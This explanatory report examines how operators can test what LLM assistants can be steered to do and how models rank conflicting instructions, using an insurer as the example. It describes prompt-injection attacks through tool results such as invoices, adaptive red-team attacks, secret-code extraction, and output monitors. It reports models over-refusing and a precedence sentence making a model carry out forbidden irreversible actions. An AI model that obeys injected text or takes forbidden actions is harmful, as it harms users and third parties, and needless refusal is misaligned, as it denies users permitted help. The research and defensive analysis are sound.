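It's unclear from these studies whether fine-tuning or activation steering has fewer side effects on the same task. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned models but did not steer activations, and the SteerEval comparison covers vectors and prompts but no fine-tuned models. For plain language, the insurer could sensibly try a prompt first, then a program that scores a few drafts, and consider fine-tuning only if the replies still miss the target. A vector might help with a broad trait such as warmth, if the insurer runs an open-weight model anyway. It would be a poor safeguard against promised payouts, because the insurer allows only one failing conversation in 10,000, and a method that pushes some inputs the wrong way could create promises in conversations where the unsteered model would have made none.

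## Estimating which behaviours an operator can reach at all

A steerability test compares the reply a model gave with the reply the operator wanted. When the two differ, the operator may have chosen the wrong wording, or no wording may work. If the insurer's assistant keeps writing at grade 9 when the insurer wants grade 6, rewriting the prompt will help only if some wording can produce grade 6 text. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs move a system from one condition to another, treats these as separate problems. Engineers first establish which outcomes the available inputs can produce, and only then design a controller to produce them.

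### A conversation as a control system

Cheng and colleagues at Apple apply this approach to dialogue in GenCtrl, the toolkit they released in January 2026. They describe a conversation in four parts. The state x is the text at a given point in the conversation, and the input u is whatever the controlling party adds to it. The dynamics φ produce the next reply from the earlier states and inputs, and the readout h turns that reply into a measured value y:

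xₜ = φ(xₜ₋₁, …, x₀; uₜ₋₁, …, u₀)

yₜ = h(xₜ)

Here t counts the turns, and x₀ is the starting context, the text present before the first request. In the insurer's case, x₀ might be a customer's question with two pages of policy wording, and u an instruction to answer at grade 6. The dynamics are the rented model, its sampling settings and any hidden instructions from the developer. The readout is the Flesch–Kincaid formula. The insurer has to be able to run φ but doesn't have to know how it works.

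The reachable set from a starting context contains every value y that some permitted sequence of inputs can produce by turn t. Suppose the insurer can get its assistant to write at any grade from 4 to 11 when a customer asks a short question about travel cover, but only at grades 8 to 14 when the customer has pasted in policy wording. The controllable set contains the values reachable from every starting context, which here are grades 8 to 11. Grade 6 is outside it because the assistant can reach that grade only for the short question.

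Requiring a value to be reachable from every starting context is strict, because one unusual context can exclude it. Cheng and colleagues therefore define the α-controllable set as the values reachable from at least a share 1 − α of starting contexts. In their example, a model has four possible opening texts and is asked for sentences of 1 to 10 words. It can produce sentences of 2, 3, 5 and 8 words from exactly three of the four openings, though which three can differ by length. Those four lengths form the controllable set when α = 0.25, but none of them qualifies when α = 0.

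### The first applications to language models

Two papers from 2023 applied these ideas to language models. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) considered whether someone could bring a chatbot to any state by choosing suitable prompts. They formally defined meaning and derived conditions under which a bot is controllable within the space of meanings. They also pointed out that an attacker could steer a controllable bot towards any state. Their argument was mathematical, and Cheng and colleagues object that such theories often depend on impractical assumptions.

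In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Bhargava and colleagues measured reachable sets directly. They took passages from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and looked for short prompts that would make a model produce a particular next token. Prompts of at most ten tokens could produce the correct next token more than 97% of the time. The experiments also suggested that a prompt can sometimes produce an output that was improbable without it. So even if the insurer's model rarely makes a promise unprompted, some customer message might still produce one. However, a single token is far simpler than the properties an operator cares about, such as the reading level of a whole reply.

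### How GenCtrl estimates the controllable set

Nobody can try every prompt in every context, so GenCtrl estimates the set from random samples:

1. Divide the readout into N bins.
2. From one starting context, draw m inputs at random, run a dialogue with each, and record the bins in which the results fall.
3. Repeat this for k randomly drawn starting contexts.
4. Keep only the bins that came up from every context.

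For a readout with fixed categories, such as odd and even, each category is a bin. A continuous score needs a tolerance, γ, because a model that writes in whole words may never score exactly one third. Scores from 0 to 1 with a tolerance of 0.1 give ten bins.

The operator also chooses a threshold p. GenCtrl treats a bin as negligible if a randomly drawn input has less than a probability p of producing it. A bin at or above the threshold escapes all m draws with a probability of at most (1 − p)^m. Since there are at most N such bins, the chance of missing any of them is at most N × (1 − p)^m. Keeping this below an accepted risk δ_R gives the number of inputs per context:

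m ≥ the larger of N and log(δ_R ÷ N) ÷ log(1 − p)

The number of contexts follows from similar reasoning. A bin that is reachable from fewer than a share 1 − α of contexts has less than a (1 − α)^k chance of surviving all k comparisons, if the estimate for each context is accurate. The second bound is

k ≥ log(ε × δ_C) ÷ log(1 − α)

where ε is the largest error the operator will accept from bins that wrongly remain in the set, and δ_C is the accepted risk of exceeding that error. The overall confidence is at least (1 − δ_C) × (1 − δ_R)^k.

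Suppose the insurer divides grades 3 to 13 into ten bins and chooses p = 0.05 and δ_R = 0.001. It wants values that are reachable from 90% of contexts, so α = 0.1, and it sets ε and δ_C to 0.05. Then

inputs per context: log(0.0001) ÷ log(0.95) ≈ 179.6, so m = 180

contexts: log(0.0025) ÷ log(0.9) ≈ 56.9, so k = 57

dialogues: 180 × 57 = 10,260

confidence: 0.95 × 0.999^57 ≈ 0.90

For higher confidence, the toolkit searches for the values of δ_R and δ_C that need the fewest dialogues. Cheng and colleagues wanted 95% confidence in their formality experiment, which took 204 inputs from each of 61 contexts, or 12,444 dialogues. At the same threshold, using twenty bins instead of ten would raise the insurer's 180 inputs to only 194. Halving the threshold to 0.025 would raise the 180 to 364.

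The bounds apply to models of any size and require no knowledge of their internals, but they can overestimate how many samples are needed. To check the first bound, the researchers scored 10,000 replies from one model, treated the result as the true reachable set, and ran their procedure 200 times. About 40 inputs were enough to reach the guaranteed confidence, whereas the bound required 104.

An operator should compute the sample size from the formula rather than copy it from the paper's toxicity-score example. For eight bins, p = 0.001 and an accepted risk of 0.05, the example gives a minimum of 2,204 samples, but the formula gives 5,073. The smaller number seems to come from taking one of the logarithms to base 10. With 2,204 samples, the bound guarantees only about 12% confidence instead of 95%.

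### What Apple's researchers found

The main experiments used three small open-weight models: SmolLM3-3B from Hugging Face, Qwen3-4B from Alibaba and Gemma3-4B from Google. A fourth model wrote conversation openings used as starting contexts. In the formality task, the researchers asked for a story at a specific formality level between 0% and 100%, and a neural network scored the result. After a miss, the model received an automatic message with the requested and delivered scores and whether its text was too formal or too informal. Each dialogue could last up to five turns. The researchers ran each task with and without five worked examples in the first request.

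Cheng and colleagues report coverage, the share of the readout's range that belongs to the estimated controllable set. These are the results after five turns, with the examples included and α = 0.1:

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0% to 100% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Text of 1 to 10 characters | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
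| Odd or even number | 0% | 100% | 50% |

A model's result on one task is weak evidence about its result on another. Qwen3-4B covered the whole range for formality and for odd and even numbers, but almost none for word length. An operator who has shown that a model can vary its tone still has to test whether it can vary its reading level.

Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached full coverage on formality only with both examples and repeated feedback. Without examples, none of the three models covered the whole range within five turns, and all leaned towards formal text. Examples helped Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B more than feedback did, since one turn with examples gave a larger controllable set than five turns without them. SmolLM3-3B showed the opposite pattern.

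Qwen3-4B reused wording from its examples. Asked for 25.65% formality, it wrote "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which scored 12.27% and closely followed the 25% example, "Wow I'm so tired." After the feedback, it wrote "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24%. The insurer should therefore choose examples whose content would be acceptable in its answers, because an example about a lost suitcase could easily turn up in an answer about a burst pipe.

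Feedback did not always bring the model closer to the target. In many dialogues the model overshot, even though it had been told both the requested score and its own. In one dialogue, the target was 96.31% and Qwen3-4B's first reply scored 99.72%. Told that this was too formal, it wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once." Over the next turns it replaced "at once" with "immediately", then "without delay", then "at once" again, and the score never fell below 99.6%. If the insurer's software sends drafts back with a reading score, it should limit the number of attempts and keep the best draft, since the last one may be worse.

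Across five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the share of formality levels within reach grew with model size. Calibration improved most between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and levelled off somewhere between 4 and 8 billion. Without examples, the 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for choosing formality at random. Qwen3-4B, with examples and feedback, had a median error of 0.09. The two settings differ in more than the examples, but an operator would be wise to try examples before paying for a larger model.

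The word-length result partly reflects the researchers' prompt. Models failed mostly at longer averages, where Qwen3-4B tended to produce stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". Four of the prompt's five examples averaged between 3 and 4 letters a word. The fifth, "Stop redistribution!", was labelled as averaging 10, but its words have 4 and 14 letters, an average of 9. Better examples might have raised the coverage, though probably not to 100%, since few sensible sentences average ten letters a word.

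The researchers also tested image generators, where the difference between reach and calibration is even clearer. For requests of 0 to 20 objects on a white background, the best model, FLUX-s, produced more objects when asked for more, but its median error was 3.52 objects. Position was harder to control, and the models tended to put everything in the centre. FLUX-s and SDXL reached the whole range of colour saturation, but the saturation of their images hardly depended on the request, with a correlation below 0.1. The paper's main text calls saturation "not controllable", while its appendix describes the same two models as theoretically controllable. The appendix is right by the paper's own definition, because coverage includes every value a model produces, whether or not it was the value requested.

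### Accurate on average, but not controllable

SmolLM3-3B had high average accuracy on the odd and even numbers task but zero coverage, because the two measures treat an occasional failure very differently. The zero coverage looks like a complete failure, and The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly* reports it as one.

Suppose a test asks for an even number and an odd number in each of 61 starting contexts, making 122 requests in total. In one context, the model always gives an odd number, so "even" is unreachable there and drops out of the intersection of the reachable sets. In another, it always gives an even number, so "odd" drops out too. The estimated controllable set is therefore empty, even though the model answered 120 of the 122 requests correctly, an accuracy of 98%.

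Which figure matters depends on how serious a failure would be. The insurer accepts one difficult reply in twenty, so an accuracy of 98% would be fine for reading level. For passing complaints to a human, the two failing contexts deserve attention, because they might represent a kind of customer whose complaints never reach one. GenCtrl keeps every sampled dialogue, so the insurer can look up which contexts removed a value. As Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, GenCtrl can't show why they did, because it treats the model as a black box.

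### What the guarantee is worth

The guarantee covers only the inputs, starting contexts and readout that the operator chose. Cheng and colleagues state this limit and make the practitioner responsible for the choice. In their experiments, the inputs were fixed templates with a changing number. A value outside the resulting set is one that those templates rarely or never produced, and another wording might still produce it. If grade 6 is missing from the insurer's estimate, the insurer can add other wordings to its family of prompts and test again, but it can never sample every wording.

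The experiments also used easy starting contexts, with openings unrelated to the task. Cheng and colleagues note that this avoided a problem found in earlier work, where models needed longer interaction if the preceding text conflicted with the request. Such conflicts will arise daily for an insurance assistant, for instance when a customer pastes in legal prose and the system prompt requires plain language. The insurer should draw its starting contexts from real customer messages, in the proportions in which they arrive. If only 4% of them contain pasted policy wording, an α-controllable set with α = 0.1 could leave these messages out entirely, so the insurer should test that group separately.

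The definition also allows a different input for each context. Suppose "write for a ten-year-old" produces grade 6 for travel questions but not for pasted policy wording, and "use sentences of ten words" does the reverse. Grade 6 then belongs to the controllable set because it is reachable from both contexts, although neither instruction works for both. An insurer, however, has to write its system prompt before it knows what the customer will ask, so it needs to know how often each prompt works across contexts. It can measure this by trying the same list of prompts in every context and calculating the share of contexts in which each prompt produces the required grade.

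### Errors in the estimated set

The estimate tends to include too much. For a continuous readout, each observed value counts as covering everything within the tolerance γ of it, so one text with a formality of 0.50 covers the range from 0.40 to 0.60. The estimate can also include rare values. A grade that 4% of inputs produce is below the threshold of p = 0.05 and should not count, but 180 draws will produce it at least once in more than 99.9% of contexts, and it has about a 96% chance of remaining after all 57 comparisons. The proof of the second bound assumes that each context's estimate is accurate, so it doesn't allow for this error.

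The estimate can leave out a value that belongs in the set, although Cheng and colleagues say it never does. With α = 0.1, a value that is reachable from 95% of contexts belongs to the α-controllable set, but it has only a 0.95^57 chance, about 5%, of being reached from all 57 sampled contexts, so the intersection will usually remove it. The insurer can avoid the problem by recording the share of contexts from which each grade appeared, which requires no further dialogues.

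Even a correct estimate gives little information about reliability. With p = 0.05, a value can count as reachable if one input in twenty produces it. When a model always chooses the most probable token, the insurer can save the input that worked and expect the same result from the same context. When the model samples its tokens, as most chat products do, the same input may give grade 6 one day and grade 9 the next. When Cheng and colleagues repeated their language experiments with sampling, the broad pattern held, but the results varied more and followed the requests less closely.

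For the ban on promised payouts, the insurer would apply the method to the customer instead, checking whether a customer can get the model to promise a payout. The customer's messages would be the inputs, and "promise" and "no promise" the two bins. A threshold of 0.05 would be useless here. Under the bound, the insurer would need about 36,900 inputs for each context to detect a promise that one message in 10,000 provokes, with a 5% risk of missing it. Random messages would also poorly represent a customer who is deliberately trying to get a promise.

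### Several properties at once

Cheng and colleagues regard joint properties as an open problem. If the insurer wants to know which combinations of reading level and formality it can reach, ten bins for each make 100 combinations. The threshold has to fall too, because 100 equally likely combinations would come up only 1% of the time each. The cost rises accordingly, with the other settings unchanged from the earlier example:

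| Properties | Bins | Threshold p | Inputs per context | Dialogues with 57 contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading level | 10 | 0.05 | 180 | 10,260 |
| Reading level and formality | 100 | 0.01 | 1,146 | 65,322 |
| Reading level, formality and length | 1,000 | 0.001 | 13,809 | 787,113 |

Cheng and colleagues reply that properties often vary together, so fewer combinations occur than the full grid contains. They also recommend coarser bins, such as "safe" and "unsafe". Coarser bins suit an operator well. The insurer only needs to know whether it can get a reply that is at grade 7 or below, reasonably formal and complete, which is a single yes-or-no readout. With two bins and the original threshold, this takes 149 inputs per context, or 8,493 dialogues. The correlation between properties is less reassuring, because it causes many unwanted side effects. If a model's plain replies are nearly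 always casual, the grid has fewer occupied cells, but the insurer may need one of the empty ones.

### Larger models and related work

The Decoder notes that the study stopped at 14 billion parameters and left out the frontier models of the time, such as GPT-5. Developers have since released much stronger models, and nobody seems to have published a GenCtrl estimate for any of them. Coverage grew with size across the Qwen3 models, which suggests that larger models can reach more behaviours. It's harder to guess whether they also match requests more closely, because calibration had already levelled off well below 14 billion parameters. The low scores in the table are therefore weak evidence about the model an insurer would rent today.

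Most related work addresses other questions. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, describes studies that treat a model as a dynamical system and analyse its internal representations, including how far outside inputs can move them. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) applies reachability to the model's internal state as it writes each token, to steer it away from unsafe output. The full state grows with every token, so the method uses a simplified version of fixed size. Like activation steering, it is not available to customers of closed models. The SteerEval benchmark from Xu and colleagues is more relevant to operators, but it does not estimate a controllable set, and the models it tested were also small.

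An insurer can run GenCtrl's procedure on a closed model, since the procedure only requires sending prompts and scoring replies. The published toolkit loads models that run locally, so the insurer's engineers would have to connect it to the developer's API or write the sampling loop themselves. At five turns per dialogue, 10,260 dialogues would produce up to 51,300 replies. A program can score all of them for reading level in minutes. A person or a judge model would have to grade them for complaints or promised payouts, and the judge's errors could add values to a context's reachable set or remove them. Adding a value by mistake is easier, because it takes only one wrong verdict, whereas removing one requires the judge to miss every reply that showed it in that context.

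## Whose instruction prevails when instructions conflict

An operator may not get the reply it wants, even when the model can produce it, because someone else in the conversation has asked for a different one. The insurer's assistant receives text from the developer, the insurer and the customer, and from the documents and records it looks up. Sometimes no reply can follow all the instructions in that text. Tests such as IFEval don't measure how a model handles these conflicts, because the instructions in each test prompt are compatible.

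### The order of priority

Developers train their models to rank the sources of instructions, and they call the ranking the instruction hierarchy. Wallace and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 with three ranks. As Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, recount, the system message from the model's provider came first, the user's message second, and tool messages, the results that other software returns to the model, last. OpenAI has since added a "developer message" between the first two, so the present order is

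system > developer > user > tool

"Developer" here means the operator, whoever builds an application on the model. On OpenAI's models, the insurer's standing instructions therefore rank second, below OpenAI's own. On an open-weight model, the insurer can usually write the system message itself.

Tool results have the lowest priority because anyone may have written them. A customer could upload a plumber's invoice containing an instruction to confirm the claim. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

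Guo and colleagues state the rule for combining the ranks as a formula. Let B₀ be all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the source at rank i, starting from the top. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one reply belongs to both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Each source may narrow the choice that the sources above it have left, but it can't empty it or widen it again.

Suppose a customer writes, "Just tell me you'll pay for the ceiling, in two sentences at most." OpenAI's rules allow all three of these replies:

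| Possible reply | Insurer: no promise | Customer: promise payment | Customer: two sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, we'll pay for it. Don't worry." | Breaks it | Follows it | Follows it |
| Two sentences that explain the cover and offer to open a claim | Follows it | Breaks it | Follows it |
| Four paragraphs that do the same | Follows it | Breaks it | Breaks it |

The insurer's rule excludes the first reply. Neither of the other two promises payment, so the assistant ignores the demand for that promise. The length limit still applies because one of them, the second reply, is short enough, so the assistant should send that one.

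This works only if the customer's two demands count separately. The formula puts everything a source asks for into one set. Under a literal reading, the customer is making a single demand, for a promise in two sentences. No permitted reply can meet that demand, so her whole message would be ignored and the four-paragraph reply would be as good as the short one. Guo and colleagues probably don't intend this, since they write that the model should ignore the conflicting instructions. But the insurer's graders need to know that when a customer makes one forbidden demand, her other demands still apply.

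Under the formula, an instruction in a tool result, such as the plumber's invoice, counts whenever it is compatible with the other instructions. If the invoice contains an instruction to answer in capital letters and the insurer has no rule about capitals, the assistant should use them. An insurer should prefer the reading in *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), which treats the same behaviour as a failure because a tool result supplies information and has no authority to issue new instructions.

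An assistant can't simply ignore every request in a document. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks when a new model will be released. If the user wants a summary of the inbox, the assistant only has to report the question. If the user wants the emails answered, the assistant should treat the question as a request to act on, which may conflict with a rule against sharing project details.

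### How OpenAI trained a model to keep the order

A model rewarded for following the higher-ranked instruction may learn to earn the reward by refusing any request that seems to involve a conflict. Guo and colleagues designed the training data they released in March 2026 to prevent this.

Each task contains a higher-ranked instruction, such as a banned word or a PIN to protect, and a gap for a lower-ranked message. A second model, which has no safety training, writes a message to fill the gap. It is told whether the message made the model in training break the higher-ranked instruction, and it revises the message until it runs out of attempts. Reinforcement learning then trains the first model on the finished conflict, and a short program scores that model's answers. Because the attacking model always works against the latest version of the model in training, its attacks get harder to resist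 as training goes on.

The underlying tasks are easy, so a failure reflects the conflict rather than the difficulty of the work. Programs do all the grading because a model can learn to exploit a judge model's mistakes. Some tasks look forbidden but are allowed. In one, the higher-ranking message gives a password and adds that it is not confidential, and a model fails if it refuses to reveal the password.

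The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini, a small and by now old OpenAI model:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness against people who adapt their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Operator's instruction kept against a user's | 83% | 95% |
| OpenAI's instruction kept against an operator's | 86% | 86% |
| Chat replies preferred to those of o1, an older model | 71% | 66% |
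| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The human attackers were 127 paid workers, who shared a bounty, usually $510, for each target they broke. Some attacks in the study's other tests posed as messages from a higher authority. The workers could keep refining their attacks, and they averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained model, up from 33 against the original. They still succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, or 7.1% when the same model also checked each reply before sending it. An insurer will rarely face people this persistent, but it can't rely on the hierarchy to stop every attack.

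The losses in chat quality are slight, as Guo and colleagues say, but they affect every conversation, including those with honest customers, while the gain in robustness matters only when instructions conflict. The trade-off is probably justified for an assistant that can move money, but might not be for one that only explains policy terms.

Leaving out the tasks that only look forbidden raised average robustness further, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but lowered helpfulness on the safety tests from 77.3% to 61.3%. A buyer who compared the two versions only on robustness would have picked the one that refuses more, so the insurer should always ask for a vendor's refusal figures along with its robustness figures. OpenAI ran these tests on its own model, and several of the tests are private.

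### What outside tests found

McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, five times each. In some, a user asks for something the system prompt forbids. In the others, a tool result contains text meant to interfere with the user's task. Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. The average was 84.6% when the challenge came from a user and 69.6% when it came from a tool result.

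The average scores also depended on the kind of rule:

| Kind of rule | A user challenges it | A tool result challenges it |
|---|---|---|
| Topics and stance | 93.8% | Not tested |
| Permitted targets and values of a tool call | 91.5% | 76.7% |
| Format and wording | 84.5% | 49.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Confidential information | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| Which tools the model may use | 71.0% | 77.7% |
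| Keeping to the user's task | Not tested | 66.6% |

The insurer's rule about discussing only its own products belongs to the first row, where models did best. The low figure for tools comes mostly from bans on all tools, which models obeyed in 53.2% of cases, compared with 89.5% for bans on a single tool. An insurer that wants no refunds at night should therefore remove the refund tool at night rather than tell the model not to use it.

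A model that scores well against instructions from users can still score poorly against instructions in documents. Grok 4.20 with reasoning scored 92.7% against users and 61.2% against documents, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% and 100%. Both models have successors, and the difference between a model's two scores is more useful to an operator than its rank. If the insurer's assistant reads uploaded invoices, the insurer has to test it with invoices.

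Stronger wording in the system prompt raised average compliance on the same set of requests, from 78.3% when the prompt only stated the rule to 93.2% when it added that the model should reject attempts to get around it. A third version also prescribed the exact refusal, and average compliance fell to 85.0%, with DeepSeek V3.1 dropping from 88.6% to 41.1%. Replies to that version had to give the prescribed refusal as well as keep the rule, so the drop doesn't show that models broke the original rule more often. The effects of warnings about untrusted tool results varied widely between models. The most detailed warning raised Grok 4.20's score from 31.0% to 88.9% but left the weakest model, Qwen 3 235B, at about 5%.

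### Place in the prompt against rank

A system prompt differs from a user's message in three ways: it comes first, it arrives in a channel reserved for it, and it reads like a policy. To separate the effects of these differences, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, kept each instruction's text fixed and changed how it reached the model. They tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families, most of them with reasoning both on and off, and used a program to score almost 1.9 million replies. In a typical conflict, the operator's policy requires field names in one style and the user asks for another.

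When the operator's instruction came first and a conflicting one came later, Qwen 3 followed the operator's in 6% to 17% of the replies that obeyed one or the other, Qwen 3.5 in 12% to 42%, and the two gpt-oss models in 63% and 76%. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models on the instruction hierarchy, which may explain their higher rates, though the model families also differ in other ways.

In tasks that required a tool call or a file, every model followed the operator's instruction less often when it was in the official channel than when the same words were in a labelled user message. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. One possible cause is that all three model families also put the tool descriptions in the official channel, so the instruction sat next to a block of technical text. Laddha and colleagues can't separate the effect of that text from the effect of the channel itself.

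Most of these instructions were single lines, which overstated the operator's control in at least one model family. In 50 of the scenarios, the researchers also placed each line inside realistic text, such as an operator's prompt of about 200 words. The share of conflicts in which the model followed the operator's line then fell by 15 to 30 percentage points on gpt-oss. On the Qwen models, it rose in some cases and fell in others. An operator who tests a rule in a short prompt may therefore get a different result with the full prompt.

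These figures seem to contradict the 84.6% in *IH-BENCHMARK*. The choice of models explains only part of the difference, since open-weight models averaged 78.6% there. The kind of instruction probably matters more. McCauley and colleagues mostly tested prohibitions and limits, while Laddha and colleagues set one preference against another, and a later preference can easily look like a correction of an earlier one. If so, "write in plain language" is easier to override than "write in plain language even if the customer asks for legal wording". The insurer should use the second form for rules that customers may not change and the first for rules they may.

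Instructions of the same rank can also conflict. The usual convention is that the later instruction replaces the earlier one, and Guo and colleagues wrote this into the instructions for the model that checked replies in their experiments. But when two conflicting instructions appeared in the same message, the models that Laddha and colleagues tested followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time. If an insurer adds a new rule at the bottom of its system prompt without deleting the old one, the model may still follow the old one.

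Such a conflict can be harder to spot than two contradictory rules. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) puts two personas of equal standing into one system prompt without a rule for choosing between them. The insurer does much the same when its marketing staff add "be a warm, reassuring adviser" to a prompt in which the claims department has already asked for a cautious adviser.

### More ranks than four

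Real organisations have more than four levels of authority. The insurer might want group policy to outrank the travel team's rules, and the travel team's rules to outrank a single branch's notes. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can follow such an order when the prompt labels each instruction with its rank. Its 853 tasks have up to 12 ranks. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of them. GPT-5.4, the best model in *IH-BENCHMARK*, passed 39.4%.

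Part of this comes from having to meet many requirements at once. The non-coding tasks have an average of 12.8 instructions that the reply must satisfy, and missing one fails the task. But the ranking itself also lowers accuracy. Zhang and colleagues made versions of the coding tasks that kept the number of winning instructions fixed and changed only the ranks and conflicts around them. Accuracy fell by 7 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model, between the easiest version (6 ranks, no conflicts) and the hardest (12 ranks, up to 11 conflicts).

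GPT-5.4 scored 15.5% on the coding tasks without reasoning and 60.9% at the high reasoning setting. It remained sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. When the researchers slightly changed the numbers on the labels but kept their order, 16.4% of its results switched between pass and fail.

The insurer can avoid most of this problem because it knows its own order of authority before any customer writes. Its staff, or a program, can settle the conflicts in advance and give the model one consistent set of rules, so the model has to decide only the conflicts that nobody could foresee.

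### Three places where obedience can fail

A transcript can show that a model broke a rule but not why. Kariyappa and Suh, at NVIDIA, divide the process of handling conflicting instructions into three stages: identifying the relevant instructions, resolving the conflict between them, and carrying out the decision in the reply. For models that show their reasoning, the researchers had an evaluator model read the reasoning and find the first stage that went wrong.

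Which instruction prevailed varied by model, task and conversation length. When the two instructions were close together, Qwen3.6-35B mostly failed at resolving the conflict. With more harmless turns between them, it increasingly failed to mention the higher-ranking instruction at all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had few failures on safety tasks, and most of those came at the last stage. In one such failure, the system prompt contained a secret code and forbade revealing it, and the user asked for the instructions as pseudocode. The model's reasoning included a statement that the code must not appear, but the pseudocode in its reply contained the code.

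The right fix depends on the stage at which the model fails. If the model has overlooked the payout rule, repeating it next to the customer's latest message may help. If the model recognizes both instructions but chooses the wrong one, it needs a clearer statement of which has priority. If its reasoning is right but its reply is wrong, only a check on the draft will catch the error.

Such checks can work even with a model that has just failed to follow its instructions. In one experiment, the system prompt told Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English, and the last message asked for French. The model kept to English in 61.7% of cases after one harmless turn and in none after eight. But when asked in a separate prompt whether the instructions conflicted, or whether the reply had broken the rule, it was almost always right. Kariyappa and Suh turned both questions into monitors. The first checks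 for conflicts while the model is writing, which adds little delay. The second checks the draft and has the model rewrite it if necessary, which delays every reply. Across three models, the better monitor removed 81% to 99% of the failures on rules of format and wording. Against attackers who adapted to the monitors, the reduction for GPT-5.3 was 45%.

Guo and colleagues found that several extra safeguards, including repeating the higher-ranking instruction after the user's message, helped the original GPT-5-Mini. On the trained version, the same safeguards reduced general ability more than they improved robustness, and some made robustness worse.

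### One sentence that settled too much

The simplest way to resolve a conflict is to write down which instruction prevails. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, tested what happens when an operator states such a rule in general terms. Each of his 52 scenarios sets a saved note about the user's wishes against a skill file, a set of written procedures that the operator loads into the prompt. Neither has an agreed rank. In 13 scenarios, the procedure requires an action that the user's note forbids, such as migrating a database or deleting accounts.

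GPT-OSS-20B followed the procedure in 28% of these permission conflicts but usually declined to act. Pandey then added a sentence to the top of the prompt that gave skill files "absolute and total precedence" in any contradiction, and the model carried out the forbidden action in 90% of runs. The sentence didn't mention safety, permission or irreversible actions, and an operator could easily have written it to settle which server address is current.

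The sentence also worked as intended in many cases. The same model followed the procedures in 97% to 100% of the other conflicts, and the rate for Llama 3.3 70B rose from 32% to 83% in conflicts about format. The sentence failed with the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, in conflicts about facts and methods, where the model still followed the user's note most of the time.

The study is small, with one author, three open-weight models and 39 runs behind each percentage. But the jump from 28% to 90% is far too large to be chance. Pandey separates the measurement from his judgment of it. Someone who wants procedures to take precedence will see an improvement, while he thinks the system should have preserved the user's ban on an irreversible action.

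The insurer might face this conflict when a customer has asked it never to cancel any cover without phoning her first, but a procedure requires the assistant to cancel duplicate policies at once. The instruction "Company procedures always take precedence" would give the worst result, because the assistant would cancel her cover without a call. A better instruction would be that procedures decide the wording and the order of steps, but that the assistant asks before taking an action that can't be undone if one source forbids it. Above all, the insurer should rerun its whole test after adding any sentence about precedence, including the parts that seem unrelated.

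### What an operator cannot override

Developers reserve some decisions for themselves. OpenAI's public rules, the Model Spec, have five levels of authority, which Zhang and colleagues list as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody outside OpenAI can change a root rule, such as the ban on sexual content involving minors. Guidelines are defaults, for example about style, that operators and users can replace. The insurer's instructions have developer-level authority, so they can make the assistant terser than OpenAI's guidelines would, but they can't loosen a root rule.

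Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 that describes the relationship more like employment. Claude should follow an operator's unexplained instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. An airline might tell it not to discuss the weather, and Claude should assume, as a new employee would, that the airline doesn't want to seem to predict delays. The benefit of the doubt shrinks as the possible harm grows. An operator may restrict what Claude does for users, but may not turn it against them. Whatever the system prompt contains, Claude should

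- tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere;
- give basic safety information or point to emergency services when someone's life is at risk;
- never deny being an AI to a person who sincerely asks;
- refuse to deceive users in ways that damage their interests, or to help with clearly illegal acts against them.

Most of this doesn't hinder an honest insurer, but it does affect the specification. The rule that the assistant discusses only the insurer's products needs an exception for a customer who reports water running into the fuse box. The assistant may decline to talk about pension tax, but it must not pretend it didn't understand the question. If the insurer's testers mark emergency help or an open refusal as a failure, they will be asking for behaviour the developer has trained the model not to produce.

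Both documents describe intended behavior, which a model may not always follow. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5-Mini followed OpenAI's instruction over an operator's in 86% of conflicts, both before and after the training. An operator therefore cannot be sure whether a model will follow the developer's rule or the operator's conflicting instruction.

### How far a model should obey

Operators have a strong case for obedience. An insurer can test whether its assistant follows a written rule, but it can't write a test for a scruple it doesn't know about. A customer who doesn't get an answer can't tell whether the assistant broke the rule with good intentions or malfunctioned. Li and colleagues' argument that good values don't excuse a model from yielding to legitimate authority also supports obedience.

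Users and third parties also have a stake in the reply. Users normally can't see the system prompt or object to it, and third parties aren't in the conversation. For example, when a flooded flat damages the one below, the claim file holds the neighbour's name, address and losses, and neither the insurer nor its customer has much reason to protect her. If every model did whatever its operator asked, her protection would depend entirely on the operator. Fixed limits set by the developer protect her whoever the operator is, but also cause some unnecessary refusals.

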